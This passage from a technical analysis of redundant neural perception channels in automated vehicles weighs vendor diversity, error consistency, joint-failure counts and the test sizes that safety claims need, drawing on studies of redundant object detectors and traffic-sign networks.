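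The share of common failures also depends on the images. In the earlier example of hard and easy frames, channel B shares 30% of channel A's misses. Moving the vehicle to night work raises this to 48%, with the same hardware, networks and maintenance. A single β therefore can't describe the pair on both kinds of work.

The standard also provides little basis for scoring new questions about training data. Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that it doesn't explain where its existing scores come from, which makes it hard to extend. Asking whether the backbones share a web archive would be sensible, but nobody knows how many points the answer should earn. A report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instead starts from the nature of common-cause failures and considers which kinds of diversity compensate for them. By that reasoning, a change of vendor deserves credit only for the shared causes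 of failure it removes.

### Which evidence is strongest?

The table ranks the evidence a maker could offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can refute | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Different supplier names | Nothing | That the backbones differ at all |
| Disclosed lineage | A claim of separate development | That the channels make different errors |
| Calibrated similarity on the maker's road images | A claim that nearly identical backbones are diverse | That dissimilar backbones lead to different errors |
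| Error consistency (κ) of the finished channels | A claim that the channels fail independently | How often both fail on the road |
| Joint failures counted on hazardous encounters | A claimed joint failure rate that is too low | A very low rate without a very large test, or safety in untested conditions |

Lineage is the easiest evidence to check, and it can rule out diversity early if one backbone was distilled from the other. The check should also cover the readouts, including who labelled the driving images. If a developer won't disclose its data, the maker should treat the overlap as unknown, because nondisclosure isn't evidence that the data differ.

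A low similarity score, even after null calibration, is not evidence that two channels make different errors, so the score is most useful for ruling out pairs before the maker pays to build and test both channels.

Error consistency ranks higher because it is calculated from the decisions of the finished channels. But the same κ can correspond to very different risks that both channels miss the same hazard. At a κ of 0.29, two channels that each miss 1% of hazards will both miss the same hazard about 0.3% of the time, while two that each miss 5% will do so about 1.6% of the time. Only a count of joint failures measures this risk directly, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the labels and the choice of encounters.

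### How many trials does a claim need?

If the 10,000 frames in the table are independent, the 30 joint misses give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20% to 0.43% for the joint failure rate, which rules out the 0.01% expected if the channels failed independently. The benefit of adding B is less certain. B missed 30 of the 100 frames that A missed, so the true share could be about 21% to 40%, which means that adding B cuts A's misses by a factor of between 2.5 and 4.7.

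If a test of n independent trials produces no joint failures, the true joint failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of p, the probability of seeing no joint failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To claim fewer than one joint failure per million hazards, a maker therefore needs about three million trials without one. If one joint failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

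Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much evidence such claims would need for a whole vehicle. They started from the 2019 death rate on German roads, four per billion kilometres, and assumed that the public would expect automated cars to be at least ten times safer. Testing perception directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and labelling them by hand would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual output. Automatic labelling would be cheaper, but the labelling model might miss the same objects as the channels.

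The amount of testing that redundancy saves depends heavily on how correlated the channels' errors are. If the channels are independent, a maker can test each one separately against a much less demanding target. Gottschalk and colleagues found that this reduces the requirement to about 52 million frames in the most favourable case. An error correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 37 billion. (For channels with equal miss rates, this correlation is the same as κ.) They also calculated that proving the correlation low enough takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly. That makes sense, because near-independence is mostly a claim about how rarely both channels fail, and joint failures are the rarest events in the test.

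The measured correlations were far above 0.01. Two small networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. It fell to 0.58 when the networks had separate training images, different architectures and different starting weights, and nearly all of the drop came from the separate images. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, it fell from 0.73 to 0.65. These networks are too small and too old to predict how today's backbones would behave, but they show that separate development can reduce error correlation only slightly.

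An example from Werling and colleagues shows why assuming independence is both attractive and dangerous. A vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the vehicle fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

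However, they also report that lidar and radar can both miss a stationary object because they can't separate it from the background. Suppose both sensors miss an object for this reason in one encounter in 10,000. The vehicle then fails at least nine times as often as the calculation predicts, and the 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case. Two cameras with different vendors' backbones have less reason to fail separately than lidar and radar, which work on different physical principles.

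### Repeated frames and missing conditions

These calculations assume independent trials, but successive video frames are not independent. A pedestrian in view for five seconds appears in 150 frames at 30 frames a second. If each channel either detects or misses a pedestrian for the full five seconds, three million frames amount to only 20,000 encounters. With no joint failures, the upper bound rises from one per million to 150 per million. The table's 10,000 frames might come from just 67 encounters, and all 30 joint misses might involve one pedestrian.

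Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken 10 metres apart have little correlation. This is reasonable for a changing background but less so for a hazard, because a pedestrian first seen from 50 metres away would count as several trials. It is safer to count each encounter once, as a joint failure if neither channel detects the pedestrian in time to brake. Encounters on the same street on the same night may still be correlated.

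A maker can learn more from each trial by testing hard cases and weighting the results by how common those cases are. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard and both channels miss 300 of 1,000 hard test encounters. Hard cases contribute about 0.27 to 0.33 percentage points to the overall joint failure rate. This range is narrower than the table's and requires a tenth as many trials. The other 99% of encounters still need testing. A thousand ordinary encounters without a joint miss would not rule out a joint miss rate of 0.3% among them, which would add about as much to the overall rate as the hard cases do.

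BMW's framework uses a more elaborate version of this idea. Engineers stage rare hazards on a test track, vary factors such as rain and speed, and model how each factor affects the sensors. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping even a weak factor in the model if it affects several redundant components, because a factor that matters little to one channel may greatly affect the pair. They add that engineers can often reduce the influence of shared factors on performance but can't eliminate it.

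Two channels may still share errors after a model accounts for known factors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted test images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, as a rough measure of difficulty. Even for networks that differed in data, architecture and starting weights, the error correlation was 0.27 on letters and 0.23 on CIFAR-10 in the most uncertain group, and close to 1 in the most confident group. Wrong labels might explain some of that, but the result does not support assuming that two channels become independent once a model accounts for rain, darkness and distance.

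Weighting the test results cannot correct for a condition that nobody thought to test. The maker might test only in summer, while one in 10,000 encounters on the road involves a pedestrian against fresh snow. If both channels miss that pedestrian half the time, this condition alone causes 50 joint failures per million encounters, even if three million summer trials produced none. A random sample of three million future encounters would include about 300 of these cases, but no maker can sample encounters that haven't happened yet, and roads, clothing and vehicles keep changing.

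### Measurements on redundant object detectors

Counting also becomes more complicated when an image contains several objects, because two detectors can each be partly right. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, proposed two measures for this:

Cov_OD = 1 − average share of objects that every detector gets wrong

Cer_OD = 1 − average share of objects that at least one detector gets wrong

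The shares also include false detections. In an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog, if both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, then Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. A high Cov_OD means the detectors share few errors.

Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The two scores also give a rough estimate of κ if the detectors in a pair are about equally accurate.

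| Pair | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Approximate κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 0.922 | 0.729 | 0.33 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 0.847 | 0.725 | 0.64 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.60 |

The YOLO versions all come from one company, Ultralytics, and they share many errors. When YOLOv8n is paired with YOLOv11n, both detectors get the same 14.5% of objects wrong. Pairing YOLOv8n with FCOS, which comes from other developers, lowers that share to 7.8%, but pairing it with SSD, which also comes from other developers and has a different architecture, raises it to 15.3%. SSD and YOLOv5n have the lowest Cov_OD of all 21 pairs. A buyer who chose by developer could therefore have picked either the second-best option in the table or one of the worst.

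Adding a second camera helped about as much as adding a second YOLO version. YOLOv8n alone got 19.4% of objects wrong. Adding a second camera 30 centimetres to the side reduced the share it got wrong in both views to 15.5%. Running a different YOLO version alongside it on the original camera reduced the share both models got wrong to between 14.5% and 15.6%.

Cov_OD is an upper limit that a real system may not reach. It counts a missed object as corrected if the other detector finds it, and a false alarm as corrected if the other detector doesn't repeat it. A vehicle that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian would correct those misses but not those false alarms. When Nagao and Machida kept every detection from FCOS and SSD, the pair scored 0.551 on mAP, a standard accuracy measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.570 for FCOS alone. For a safety case,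 the maker would need to report joint misses and false alarms separately, and to test its own channels on real roads.

Other studies of redundant perception test different risks. For example, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues corrupted the weights of YOLOv5 detectors and ran each arrangement ten times in CARLA (*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*).

| Detectors in the simulated car | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
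|---|---|
| One corrupted | 9 |
| One intact, one corrupted | 6 to 7 |
| Two intact, one corrupted | 0 |
| One intact, two corrupted | 5 to 7 |

With three detectors, the car followed the majority. With two, it acted only when they agreed, so one corrupted detector could stop it from responding. Wen and colleagues show that redundancy can protect against corrupted weights even when all the detectors come from one developer. They don't show how often intact detectors share learned errors, because intact detectors never caused a collision in this short scenario. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

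Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three networks and weighted their votes by how dangerous each network's typical mistakes were. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70, for example, is much worse than confusing two warning signs. They report that the combination withstood deliberately altered images better than single networks did. Their severity scores would be useful in a count of joint failures, since two pairs of channels with the same number of joint failures can pose quite different risks.

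A percentage of the ideal benefit, like the one Nogueira and colleagues calculate, can make a pair of channels look better than it is. A similar calculation for the table gives 71%, because the second channel removes 70 of the 99 misses it would remove if the channels were independent. The pair still fails 30 times as often as independent channels would. Nogueira and colleagues therefore also report the system's reliability, and a safety case should include it too.

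### Partial benefit or fixed credit?

There is a good case that vendor diversity is a partial benefit. Littlewood and Miller's theory implies that, if the channels are equally reliable, any difference in what is hard for their developers' methods helps on average. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate from experiments with conventional software that a diverse pair fails ten to a hundred times less often than a single version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites work showing that redundant programs can be worthwhile without being independent. A second vendor also protects against some failures unrelated to how images look, such as a faulty software release that reaches every customer of one supplier.

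The case against a fixed credit is that the benefit varies too much from pair to pair. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, one pair of programs failed together as often as their individual failure counts allowed, while another failed together no more often than chance would predict. Among language models, changing the model made a large difference, but changing the vendor as well added little or nothing. The detector results show the same variation in perception. Even an accurate average over such pairs is a poor guide to the pair in a particular vehicle.

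A fixed credit could also make the vehicle less safe if the maker uses it to relax the requirements on each channel. Suppose κ stays at 0.29 and the maker lets each channel miss 2% of hazards instead of 1%. The joint failure rate then doubles, from about 0.3% to 0.6%. If the channels were independent, the joint rate at 2% misses per channel would be 0.04%.

A credit based on the pair's own test results would be easier to defend. For the pair in the table, the maker could claim a joint failure rate of no more than 0.43% on the roads tested, if the frames were independent. The claim would apply only to the versions tested. Retraining can introduce new errors, so the maker would have to count joint failures again after each update to either backbone.
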